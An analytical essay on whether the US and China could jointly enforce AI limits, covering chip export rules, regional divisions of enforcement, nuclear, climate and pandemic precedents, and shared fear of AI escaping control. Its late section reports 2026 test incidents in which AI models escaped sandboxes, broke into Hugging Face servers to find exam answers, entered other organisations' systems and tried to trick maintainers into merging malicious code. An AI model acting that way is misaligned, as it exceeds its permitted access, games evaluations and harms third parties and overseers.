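In November 2026 the United States issued the new rule on chips in foreign data centres as Trump was setting off for Asia, and the rule took effect on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. A Chinese spokesman quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) called the rule "economic coercion" that went against the two countries' "common understandings". China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington enforced it, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026).

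The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). Bessent runs both the Treasury and the AI talks, so Chinese officials had reason to let the rule lower their trust and couldn't dismiss it as the work of an agency uninvolved in the talks.

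But they also had reason not to treat it as a careful message to Beijing. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which relays a CNN report, describes divisions within the administration over chip sales. Jensen Huang had just resigned as head of Nvidia amid revelations of an affair with a Chinese woman who had worked at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. American officials were investigating Megaspeed over chips suspected of reaching China, and the scandal had drawn attention to how the Commerce Department regulated such sales. Under that pressure, the administration might have tightened the rules whatever it thought about cooperating with China.

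A trustworthy American government might also want to keep chips from a rival until the two had a deal. Suppose 60% of trustworthy governments and 90% of exploiters would have issued such a rule just before a summit. China's trust should then fall from 50% to 40%, much less than if Washington had broken a promise about AI. Washington had made no public promise to leave the chip rules alone, and it had insisted on keeping chip controls out of the September talks.

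Beijing stayed in contact with Washington. The summit went ahead, and that same week the two armed forces held talks in Shanghai on avoiding accidents at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). China had cancelled talks of this kind in 2022 after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Perhaps Chinese leaders had already assumed that Washington would keep tightening its chip controls, so they learned little from the rule. But in that case, Washington would need to send much stronger signals to change their minds.

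## Would dividing the work by region reduce the trust needed?

Washington and Beijing could try to build more trust, or they could divide the work so that they need less. Each could police only its own firms, suppliers and clients and stay out of the other's area. For example, the United States would deal with a forbidden training run in Japan, and China with one in Pakistan. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, a single US–Chinese council would oversee enforcement everywhere.

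Dividing the work by region would let each government share less information with the other. China would not have to tell the Americans who its informants in Pakistan are, and American companies in the Gulf would not have to let in Chinese inspectors. Neither government would have to accept cyber attacks or air strikes by the other in countries it cares about.

### The effect on the trust threshold

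In the earlier made-up example, a state lost 6 if it enforced while its partner cheated, so it had to be about 86% sure its partner wouldn't cheat. If dividing the work by region cut that loss to 2, the trust threshold would fall to 2/(2 + 1), or about 67%.

But dividing the work would let some projects escape enforcement. A company might move its chips into the other region when investigators came near, or each government might assume that the other was handling the case. Suppose this cuts the value of enforcing together from 4 to 3.5, while a cheater still gets 3. A faithful state then gets only 0.5 more than a cheater, and the threshold goes back up to 2/2.5, or 0.80.

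| Arrangement | Loss if the partner cheats | Value if both enforce | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint enforcement everywhere | 6 | 4 | 0.86 |
| Divided, no gaps | 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Divided, some gaps | 2 | 3.5 | 0.80 |
| Divided, larger gaps | 2 | 3.2 | 0.91 |
| Divided, some gaps, smaller saving | 4 | 3.5 | 0.89 |

The last two rows show how easily dividing the work could backfire. A loss of 2 is probably too low, because a state that was cheated would still have held back its own labs, even with the work divided.

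### Territory, supply chain or type of target

The simplest way to divide the work is by territory, giving each power a list of countries. China proposed something similar at sea in November 2009, when a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations suggested that the navies fighting pirates off Somalia "define areas of responsibility", according to Jamestown Foundation's *Priorities and Challenges in China’s Naval Deployment in the Horn of Africa*. Seatrade Maritime reported that China had been reluctant to take orders from a central command. Bruxelles2's *China acquires the right to take the lead in anti-piracy coordination* describes deep disagreement and several rounds of talks, which led to a mix of separate areas and shared coordination. China agreed to patrol one sector of the shipping corridor permanently and won approval to lead the coordination (South China Morning Post's *China to lead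 anti-piracy patrols*). So China can accept a division of labour with Western navies, but the comparison with AI projects is limited because the navies were dividing up open sea and no government was protecting the pirates.

A supply-chain rule would make suppliers of chips or cloud services answer for how they are used. A supplier already knows its customers, can threaten to cut them off, and is hard to replace. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

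This rule would give most of the work to Washington. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, examined 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, using public information up to 2024. American companies operated 48% of them by investment value and Chinese companies 5%. These figures are rough because 36% of the value had no identifiable operator and China publishes little about its data centres. But every AI project whose chips they could identify used American-designed chips.

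The two governments could also divide the work by type of target. The United States might police large data centres, because it can trace American chips, and China might pursue criminals who misuse Chinese models. This would use each country's strengths, but it would reduce the need for trust the least, because Chinese police would have to pursue criminals in countries friendly to the United States.

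A data centre in Malaysia with Nvidia chips and a Chinese tenant shows how much depends on the rule.

| Rule | Who answers for the Malaysian data centre? | What the rule handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Whoever has Malaysia on its list | Countries that both powers court |
| Supply chain | The United States for the chips, but perhaps China if a Chinese company runs the cloud service | Smuggled chips and downloaded models |
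| Type of target | Whoever covers large data centres | Gangs that a government protects |

### How Washington stopped two allies

The best evidence that a power can police its own client states comes from the 1970s, when the United States stopped Taiwan and South Korea from building nuclear weapons. Both depended on American protection and wanted the bomb partly because they doubted that the protection would last.

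Burr (2007) uses declassified cables to trace the Taiwanese case in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*. In 1973 American officials learned that Taiwan was asking French and Belgian companies about a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Taiwan's foreign minister assured the officials that his government had dropped the idea. In September 1976, after more evidence emerged, Taiwan promised that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". By the following January, its nuclear institute was in touch with a Dutch company. An inspector also found an unmonitored exit from the pond that held the research reactor's used fuel.

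The Carter administration then demanded that Taiwan shut down the reactor, send its plutonium to the United States and give up any work Washington considered useful for a bomb. It even drafted the reply it wanted from Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, according to *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (Burr, 2007). Chiang gave in, but in 1978 another American team found signs of a secret uranium enrichment program. Chiang complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but again promised to comply. Ten years later the institute's deputy director disappeared with his family, and Americans found a new laboratory suitable for extracting plutonium. Washington made Taiwan dismantle it and shut the reactor down.

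The South Korean case was shorter but involved more countries. Burr (2017) recounts in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* that President Park Chung-hee had reportedly told scientists to build bombs by 1977 and was negotiating to buy a French reprocessing plant. Canada made him ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it would sell him a reactor. In 1975 two White House aides told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that Washington could warn Seoul the plant endangered an American government loan for South Korea's second US-built power reactor (Lodal and Elliott, *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*). The aides expected this pressure to delay the plant but were pessimistic about the longer term, because South Korea would still have its reasons for wanting the bomb.

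Seoul refused at first, pointing out that Japan was allowed to do the same thing. An American memo published by the National Security Archive described "an element of bluff" in the refusal. Choi and Lee (2024) argue in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* that Seoul was using the French contract to bargain for compensation and American security guarantees. France did not object to losing the sale, as long as someone repaid its company's costs of about $4 million. South Korea gave up the plant in January 1976. Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

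American pressure did not completely stop South Korea's nuclear weapons program. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) reports that American officials had to warn that the program threatened the alliance before Park suspended the whole program in December 1976. Work on missiles resumed in September 1977, and some researchers tried to keep the nuclear option open.

Neither country has the bomb today, so the pressure worked. But stopping Taiwan took five rounds of pressure in fifteen years, along with American inspectors and CIA agents inside its nuclear institute. A government that watched its client less closely would probably have missed a lot.

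Hayes and Moon credit Park's retreat mainly to American shows of commitment, such as the bombers and warships sent to Korea after North Korean soldiers killed two Americans in August 1976. If Washington had to stop a Japanese or South Korean AI project today, it might similarly offer the ally stronger military protection. The project would stop, but China would face a closer American alliance in its own region.

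### Does Beijing have similar leverage?

China has one client that depends on it about as heavily, North Korea, which does nearly all its foreign trade with China yet built nuclear weapons against Chinese wishes. China could have cut off North Korea's oil, but it feared the collapse of the government there more than it feared its nuclear weapons. Pakistan buys most of its imported weapons from China, but China wants Pakistan to be strong enough to worry India.

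China's AI leverage is mostly in countries with little AI. Richardson and colleagues found eight countries where Chinese companies were the only identified operators by investment value, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. American companies were the only identified operators in 26. China's best leverage is probably over its own companies abroad, such as those renting data centres in Malaysia, since it can punish their owners at home. Its influence over other countries would grow if Huawei exported many more AI chips.

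Most of the likely projects would be in the American area, so China would have more to fear from American laziness than the United States would from Chinese laziness. Suppose there are no gaps between the areas, and China would lose 4 if its partner cheated while the United States would lose only 1. China would then need to be 80% sure of its partner, and the United States only 50%. Division would make the agreement easier for Washington to accept, but Beijing would still have to be persuaded.

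### Countries and models that fit neither area

A country that both powers court can use each one's offers to get better terms from the other. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) shows how India did this in the 1950s. In 1955, while the Americans were arranging a research reactor near Bombay, the head of India's nuclear program accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials later made sure the Americans heard about the benefits the Soviet Union could provide. As a result, the United States gave India better technology and looser conditions. Each superpower also wanted to make the sale because it feared the other would be too lax about weapons. American-designed reprocessing technology later helped India make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test.

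India would be at least as hard to assign today. It would not accept supervision by China, with which it has a disputed border, and it has avoided being anyone's client since independence. It also has large data-centre projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Saudi Arabia has data centres run by companies from both powers. If the two governments put it on the American list, China would have to abandon its customers there. If each government answered only for its own companies' data centres, the Saudis could move their work to whichever supplier had the looser checks. For these countries, the two powers would do better to agree on common conditions of sale, as the nuclear exporters did after India's test.

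Russia has its own nuclear arsenal and would not take orders from either power, so Beijing could hardly promise to stop a Russian military AI program. But Russia has relied heavily on Chinese goods since Western countries imposed sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine. Beijing could make a smaller promise not to supply chips for the program, and American intelligence could partly check whether it kept that promise.

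Dividing the work by region can help with open-weight models only before they are released. The United States could be responsible for American developers and China for Chinese ones, although that would leave out France's Mistral. After release, a gang in Brazil might run a Chinese model on an American company's cloud. If the company noticed, it could close the account, but the gang could then rent chips elsewhere.

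Taiwan can't go on either list, because neither government would sign a document that put the island in the other's area. A supply-chain rule might avoid the problem, because the United States could take responsibility for American-designed chips wherever they were, and nobody would have to mention Taiwan. The United States has worked around Taiwan's status before. It broke off official relations with Taiwan in 1979 to recognise the government in Beijing, but an American nuclear team inspected Taiwanese sites that May. The United States handled the arrangements through a nominally private office in Taipei.

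### Relying on a partner out of sight

A serious drawback of dividing the work by region is that each government would have to judge its partner's effort, which is already hard to observe, in the places where it sees least. The Taiwanese case shows how little a partner might see. Washington applied its pressure in secret, and Burr thinks the secrecy may have helped by giving Chiang less reason to worry about public opinion. Even at the nuclear institute, only a few officials knew that "routine maintenance" was a cover story for the reactor's shutdown in 1977.

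Suppose China had been relying on the United States to stop Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons. Chinese officials might have seen a public denial and a reactor that closed for repairs, then restarted in 1978. They could reasonably have concluded that Washington was shielding its client, when it was actually pressing Taiwan very hard.

Dividing the work by region could lower the trust Beijing needs, but it could also cancel that benefit by making American effort harder to observe. Suppose Beijing needed to be 86% sure of American effort under joint enforcement and was only 85% sure. A regional division with some gaps might lower the requirement to 80%. But if Beijing could no longer watch the Americans at work and its confidence fell to 75%, it would be five points short instead of one.

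The two governments could reduce this problem by staying out of each other's areas but still watching them. Either could report a suspicious site and ask for an answer by a fixed date. The Soviet Union did roughly this in 1977, when it told Washington about South Africa's test site and left Western governments to pressure South Africa.

### Would a division become a sphere of influence?

If a government accepts its rival's right to police AI in a region, the rival may soon claim other rights there. In June 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt accepted a British plan for the Soviet Union to take the lead in Romania and Britain in Greece. The arrangement was supposed to last three months and create no postwar spheres of influence. That October Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin agreed on shares of influence, 90% for Moscow in Romania and 90% for Britain in Greece. Stalin gave the Greek communists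 no help when British troops fought them in December. When Soviet officials forced a communist-led government on Romania the following March, Churchill felt unable to protest strongly.

The Soviet army was already occupying Romania, so Stalin might have taken control without any agreement. A Chinese duty to police data centres in Cambodia would give Beijing much less power than that army gave Stalin, but Beijing could still cite the duty when objecting to American telecoms companies or naval visits there. Vietnam, which fought a war with China in 1979, would refuse to be assigned to China, and China's other neighbours might too.

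A supply-chain rule would be less dangerous in this respect, because it wouldn't divide the world into territories and a supplier's responsibility would end with the contract. But it would also give each government more authority where its companies made more sales. Richardson and colleagues suggest that Washington could encourage American companies to keep running data centres in strategic places, so that it can regulate AI abroad through them. If Beijing did the same, both governments would have a reason to sell more computing power to the countries they were supposed to be holding back.

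## Have shared dangers overcome US–China rivalry on climate and pandemics?

Climate change and infectious disease already threaten both the United States and China, and the two governments have worked together on each, sometimes very well. But in January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) and the main climate treaty within a week. This record matters for AI because some people hope that a shared danger would make the two countries cooperate, however little they trusted each other.

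Neither climate change nor pandemics required much coercion of other countries. The US–China record on these problems is therefore better evidence of whether the two governments would cooperate at all than of whether they could police others together.

### The climate deal of 2014

For years each country's position on climate gave the other a reason to hold back. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gases only for developed countries. Todd Stern, President Obama's chief climate negotiator, writes in *The future of the Paris climate regime* (2018) that the US Senate would never have approved the protocol, mostly because it exempted China and other large developing countries. At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, China refused to let outsiders review its emissions reports until Obama walked uninvited into a meeting of the Chinese, Indian, Brazilian and South African leaders.

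On 12 November 2014 Obama and Xi announced their countries' next climate targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and about 20% of its energy would come from non-fossil sources by then. In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), they said they hoped this would "inspire other countries" to come forward before the Paris conference a year later.

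Stern said in an interview that the negotiations took about nine months and never leaked (Georgetown University, *Todd Stern*, 2019). He had doubted that China, which usually sided with developing countries, would want to appear beside the United States. Each government also had to be comfortable with the other's target, because neither president wanted to be associated with a weak one.

Both countries had their own reasons to act. In its *FACT SHEET* on the deal, the White House said the American cuts were achievable under existing law and that it expected China to meet its target because of economic reforms and plans to reduce air pollution. Stern recalled days when he could hardly see across the street from his hotel in Beijing.

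China got nearly 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources in 2024, about six years ahead of its target. Kelly Sims Gallagher, who was on the American negotiating team, said in NCUSCR's *Kelly Sims Gallagher US China Climate Action After Paris Agreement* that China had "faithfully implemented" what it promised. American emissions in 2024 were only about 20% below their 2005 level, well short of the 2025 target. China kept going while the United States fell behind, which suggests that China was motivated more by its own interests than by American reciprocity.

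The partner's promise had a bigger effect on the Paris Agreement of December 2015. It weakened the American complaint that China was doing nothing, and it encouraged other countries. Gallagher recalled that almost every country had proposed a target before the Paris talks began. The two governments also drafted a sentence that settled part of the old quarrel over developing countries. It allowed lenient reporting only for developing countries that needed it "in the light of their capacities". Stern says the two governments first agreed on it for a joint statement in September 2015.

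China's support helped Obama at home too. He wanted a treaty without binding targets so he could avoid a Senate vote, and *Paris Agreement on Climate Change* argues that he had to engage China to win other countries' support for such a treaty.

But the Paris Agreement attracted so many members partly because each country could choose its own target and faced no punishment for missing it. Stern thinks too many countries would have refused anything stricter. An AI freeze could not work that way, because a country allowed to set its own limit might set it above what its best laboratory was planning.

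In June 2013 Obama and Xi made a less famous but tougher agreement. They agreed to use the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases used in air conditioners. The amendment that followed in 2016 will ban its members from trading these gases with non-members from 2033. The ban is a mild form of denial, and probably the closest the two countries have come to joint enforcement on climate. It was much easier than denying other countries AI chips would be, because manufacturers had substitutes for the gases and no country's military position depended on them.

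### How much does each country's effort depend on the other's?

Scholars usually treat climate policy as a free-riding problem: each country would rather let others cut emissions. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, find surprisingly weak evidence for this. They argue that governments adopt climate policies whatever other countries do, and that domestic conflict between the policies' winners and losers explains the pattern just as well. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) responded to that argument in *Comment*. One difficulty with the argument is that a free rider may still cut emissions. A country might cut them by 10% for the sake of clean air when it would have cut 30% in a reliable partnership, and an observer would see only the 10%.

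Public opinion fits the idea that countries don't simply copy each other. For *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer surveyed about 3,000 people each in the United States and China and told some of them how much coal other countries were burning. Learning that Britain was burning more reduced the probability of support for the most popular climate agreement by 12 percentage points, but it stayed above 75%. Americans cared a lot about whether an agreement included China. The Chinese answers hardly changed, though most Chinese respondents had misunderstood the information. People in both countries may also want less coal simply because it pollutes their air.

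The American withdrawals from the Paris Agreement are a harsher test. President Trump took the United States out in November 2020, Biden rejoined in February 2021, and Trump left again on 27 January 2026. AsiaOne's *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says* (2026) reported that no other country had followed by June. In September 2025, when the second withdrawal was already under way, Xi promised to cut China's emissions by 7–10% from their peak by 2035. China's environment minister argued in June 2026 that the energy crisis caused by the war in Iran had strengthened the case for clean energy. China can also earn money by selling other countries solar panels and electric cars.

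The American absence still seems to have done some damage. In November a report on the Chinese financial site CFi described the European Union, Canada and New Zealand weakening some of their climate policies. Some interviewees thought it was easier for other large emitters to play down the problem once the United States had stopped trying. These governments also had domestic reasons to retreat, so it is hard to say how much the American absence contributed. The UN talks in Antalya, Turkey, which the United States did not officially attend, ended that month without agreement on a proposed pact, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

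### The climate channel after 2021

In 2021 the two countries decided to set up a climate working group. China suspended climate talks in August 2022 after Pelosi visited Taiwan, although the visit did not change the danger from climate change. In 2023 the two countries were still promising to put the group into operation (China Daily, 2023).

The climate envoys, John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, revived the work in Beijing in July 2023 and at the Sunnylands estate in California that November. Their Sunnylands statement of 14 November restarted the working group and created a technical group on methane, a greenhouse gas that earlier Chinese targets had left out. IEA's *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* lists the methane commitments. So the two governments could cooperate when relations were poor. But their cooperation relied heavily on Kerry and Xie, who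 were elderly and knew each other well, and both had left their posts by spring 2024.

Besides leaving the Paris Agreement, Washington announced on 7 January 2026 that it would withdraw from 66 international bodies and treaties, including the UN's scientific panel on climate and the 1992 convention on which the Paris Agreement is based (Columbia Law School's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*). The exit from the convention takes effect in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). A later president might reverse this, but for now almost nothing is left of official US–China cooperation on climate.

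### From SARS to Ebola

Cooperation on disease began after China covered up an outbreak of SARS, a lung infection. The disease appeared in southern China in November 2002, but the government did not report it to the WHO until February. In April a military doctor revealed that Beijing hospitals were hiding patients, and China's leaders then sacked the health minister and the city's mayor. SARS spread to more than two dozen countries and killed 774 people.

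After the scare, the two governments set up a lasting joint program on new infectious diseases in 2005, and American specialists from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) worked alongside Chinese ones in Beijing. When a new bird flu, H7N9, infected people in 2013, China published the virus's genetic sequence on the day it announced the first cases and sent samples to the American CDC within two weeks.

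In 2014 Ebola broke out in West Africa and eventually killed more than 11,000 people there. The United States sent about 2,800 troops, and China sent more than 1,000 medical workers. Both built treatment centres in Liberia. They mostly worked side by side, each with its own staff and money. The region's governments wanted their help, and no one could plausibly blame either country for the outbreak. Both wanted to stop the disease before it reached them, and China also had many citizens working in the region.

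The United States and China then both supported a new African disease agency, the Africa CDC, which opened in 2017. But disease control had become part of the rivalry before most Americans had heard of COVID-19. By early 2020 the United States was objecting to China's plan to build the agency's headquarters, because American officials feared that China would use the building to collect genetic data.

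### COVID-19

The United States cut its CDC staff in China from about 47 to 14, mostly local employees, in the first three years of Trump's first term. An American epidemiologist who had worked inside China's disease control agency left in July 2019, five months before the new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, and the US government did not replace her.

More staff might have learned something sooner, but they could not have forced Chinese officials to talk. The heads of the two countries' disease agencies spoke by phone in the first days of January 2020, but the Chinese head either did not know how easily the virus spread or was not free to say. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by about 2 January, but no sequence was made public until 11 January, when a Shanghai team released one without permission. Officials closed the team's laboratory the next day. The government did not confirm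 until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

Information was held up on the American side too. On 28 December a researcher in Beijing had submitted a nearly complete sequence to a US government database. Its staff asked for missing technical details, got no reply, and never published the sequence.

At first the two presidents were polite, and on 24 January Trump publicly thanked Xi for China's efforts and "transparency". The tone changed in March, as the virus began to kill large numbers of Americans, eventually more than a million. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US army had brought the virus to Wuhan, and Trump started calling it the "Chinese virus".

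The dispute over the virus's origin has continued ever since. In July 2021 China rejected a WHO plan for a second study that would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a laboratory accident was more likely than a natural origin. That June a WHO expert group said it could not settle the question because China had not shared the early patients' genetic sequences and other records. This secrecy makes China look guilty, but a government that expects to be blamed has reason to withhold records even if its laboratories did nothing wrong.

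Trump accused the WHO of deferring to China and announced in 2020 that the United States would leave. Biden reversed that decision. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. China had meanwhile promised the WHO an extra $500 million over five years, which helped China gain influence as the United States left.

In May 2025 the WHO's remaining members adopted a pandemic agreement with China's support but without the United States. The agreement is meant to be legally binding, but countries can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous germs and the vaccines made from them. The new target for finishing the annex is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). In September negotiators were still discussing what a country must do when it detects such a germ, and even what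 the term "pathogens with pandemic potential" should cover (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026).

### What separated success from failure?

Four conditions seem to have mattered. The table gives a rough judgment of each case.

| Case | Did acting pay without the partner? | Was blame at stake? | Were working contacts strong? | Did it affect military or technological rank? | Cooperation |
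|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, 2013–2016 | Mostly | Somewhat, over past emissions | Yes | A little | Strong |
| Disease after SARS | Yes | A little | Yes | Hardly | Strong |
| Ebola, 2014 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Useful, mostly in parallel |
| COVID-19 | For control at home, but not for sharing bad news | Heavily | No | Yes, through laboratories and vaccines | Poor |

Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most. All three successes also came before 2017, at a time when the two countries got on better in general, so good relations may have produced both the cooperation and the strong contacts. The Sunnylands statement of 2023 suggests that poor relations don't rule out cooperation, but it achieved much less than the 2014 deal.

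Blame probably did the most harm in the COVID case. A country may also suffer for reporting an outbreak honestly, as health officials elsewhere could see in November 2021. South African scientists quickly announced a new variant, Omicron, and within days the United States barred most travellers from South Africa and seven nearby countries.

### Would AI meet these conditions?

Some AI safety measures benefit a country even if no other country adopts them. China gains by protecting its banks from AI-enabled hackers whether or not the United States does the same, and both countries gain by preventing the theft of their best models. The history of climate diplomacy suggests that the two could announce such measures together and inspire other countries to adopt them.

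Clean energy can be worth building whatever other countries do, so China could keep its climate promise after the Americans left. It would have much less reason to keep a promise to stop training AI models if the Americans resumed training theirs. Suppose a country that pauses alone loses 10 to its rival and gains only 3 from reduced danger, because the rival carries on. If both pause, the loss falls to 4 and the gain rises to 8, so pausing makes sense only if the rival pauses too.

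Refusing to sell chips falls in between, because it protects China when the buyer is a gang but may only lose China a sale when the buyer is a friendly government.

AI accidents could easily cause quarrels like the one over COVID-19. If a Chinese model escaped and damaged American hospitals, Congress would want to know which company had trained it and whether Beijing had covered it up. Chinese officials would expect this and might delay their warning until they were sure the model was theirs. The two governments could make delay less tempting by agreeing beforehand that neither would impose sanctions or export controls over an incident the other had reported promptly. Congress might not respect such a promise after a disaster, but the promise could help with small incidents.

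The new AI channel provides, in effect, a phone line, but little like the CDC's old presence in Beijing. Engineers who had tested models together for years would know whom to call and what a strange result meant. They would also need permission to speak frankly, which China's disease officials apparently lacked in January 2020. A channel may also be unavailable in an emergency, because Beijing can suspend it over Taiwan or Washington can close it to save money.

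AI does worst on the last condition. Both governments see it as a source of military and economic power, while few people saw wind farms that way in 2014. Military rivalry doesn't always prevent cooperation, though. The Soviet Union proposed the worldwide eradication of smallpox in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, while the United States supplied much of the money and many of the experts. The disease was eradicated by 1980, even though the Soviet military was secretly producing smallpox as a weapon during the campaign. Vaccination protected people despite that secret program, but a secret AI project would defeat the purpose of a freeze.

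### Would a faster and deadlier threat help?

One could object that neither climate change nor COVID-19 was frightening enough to overcome the rivalry. Climate change is slow, and COVID-19 killed fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infected. An AI system that might kill everyone within months could persuade leaders to stop worrying about who is ahead.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gives this view some support. It brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war in less than two weeks, while messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. The two countries agreed to set up a direct hotline the following June and signed the partial test ban in August. Fear led them to cooperate, but only on communication and restraint, not against China's nuclear program.

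COVID-19 is evidence that a danger's speed doesn't help the two governments cooperate. The virus reached most of the world in about three months, and they cooperated less as deaths rose. In a fast emergency, each day without communication does more harm, and there is no time to establish new contacts. A higher death rate would have given both governments more reason to share information, but it would also have made their accusations against each other worse.

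The missile crisis also killed almost nobody, and both leaders could claim to have prevented a war. An AI near miss that frightened both governments equally might lead to something like the hotline. If the accident started in one country and killed people in the other, the two governments would probably argue over fault first.

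## What could fear of losing control of AI change?

Joint enforcement needs trust mainly because each country could gain by cheating. If China sheltered a client state's AI project, or the United States hid one abroad, the cheat would end up with better AI than its rival. But if the secret system would probably escape human control, the cheat would gain little from it, and a government that understood this would keep to the limits for its own sake. Even a rival that doubted this government's honesty could expect it to comply, as long as the rival believed it feared losing control.

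Several Americans made a case like this in 2026. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress argued that the two sides could discuss slowing AI down without trusting each other, as long as both understood how severe the danger was. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) described a trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April, when they told Chinese researchers and officials that neither country could manage such risks alone. They came home thinking there was a basis for structured talks.

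The argument only works if leaders are afraid, and if they fear their own country's AI as well as their rival's.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, could exploit security flaws. According to a commentary by Zhong Yan on the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, the researchers had lowered the models' safety restrictions but barred them from direct internet access. The models used a flaw to get around this barrier, inferred that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong compared them to a student who leaves an exam to search the teacher's office for the answers.

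Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had entered other organisations' systems during tests, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had altered a company's system. The Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily reported both disclosures in August. Britain's AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions in ten of 122 tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In the worst case, a model tried to trick a software project's maintainers into accepting malicious code.

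Chinese models can do this too. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the British institute's test barriers in August, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, ran tests in which some advanced models attacked real systems. Hu Naying, who works there, wrote for Xinhua in October that such cases did not prove AI was generally out of control, and that the protections ordinary users get had been switched off in some of the tests. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London, quoted in Guangming Daily, blamed OpenAI for failing to control its test and thought its warnings also served as advertising.

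These cautions are reasonable, but engineers in both countries have now seen models escape containment in tests, so neither government has to take the other's word that it can happen.

### Who is afraid?

Scientists in China and the West have been warning together for years about losing control of AI. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help. That May, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warned of an "irreversible loss of human control" in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Yao and two other prominent Chinese scholars co-wrote the paper. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to pace the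 automation of AI research.

Some Chinese companies sound less worried. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. His impression is that Chinese companies increasingly expect human-level AI but don't yet take superintelligence as seriously.

In September 2024, the Chinese government warned in its first AI safety framework that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In July 2026, Xi said AI should "always remain under human control". On 16 November, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, *Qiushi* published a stronger warning in an essay under the name Qing Yuan. The essay said that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly and repeatedly improves itself, it might develop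 unexpected goals and even threaten human survival.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, jacquesthibs reports. The *Qiushi* website repeated the passage on 27 November, so it was probably deliberate. But the passage is a short part of a long essay, much of which is about poor countries' lack of AI, slow international rulemaking and export controls. Qing doesn't ask anyone to slow down. He advises countries to build trust through less sensitive work such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, none of which would make a model less likely to escape.

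An article for Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, points out that governments also describe AI risk in ways that suit them. American talk of existential risk presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which supports its demand for a say in the rules. Even "loss of control" has several meanings in China. In the rules for AI agents that regulators issued in May, "operational loss of control" appears alongside ordinary security problems such as software flaws, and means something far less severe than human extinction.

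Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026) reports that in September Trump rejected warnings that AI could threaten humanity and said his priority was keeping the United States ahead of China. Days later he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). But on 20 November, the day after meeting Xi, he said the two "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails".

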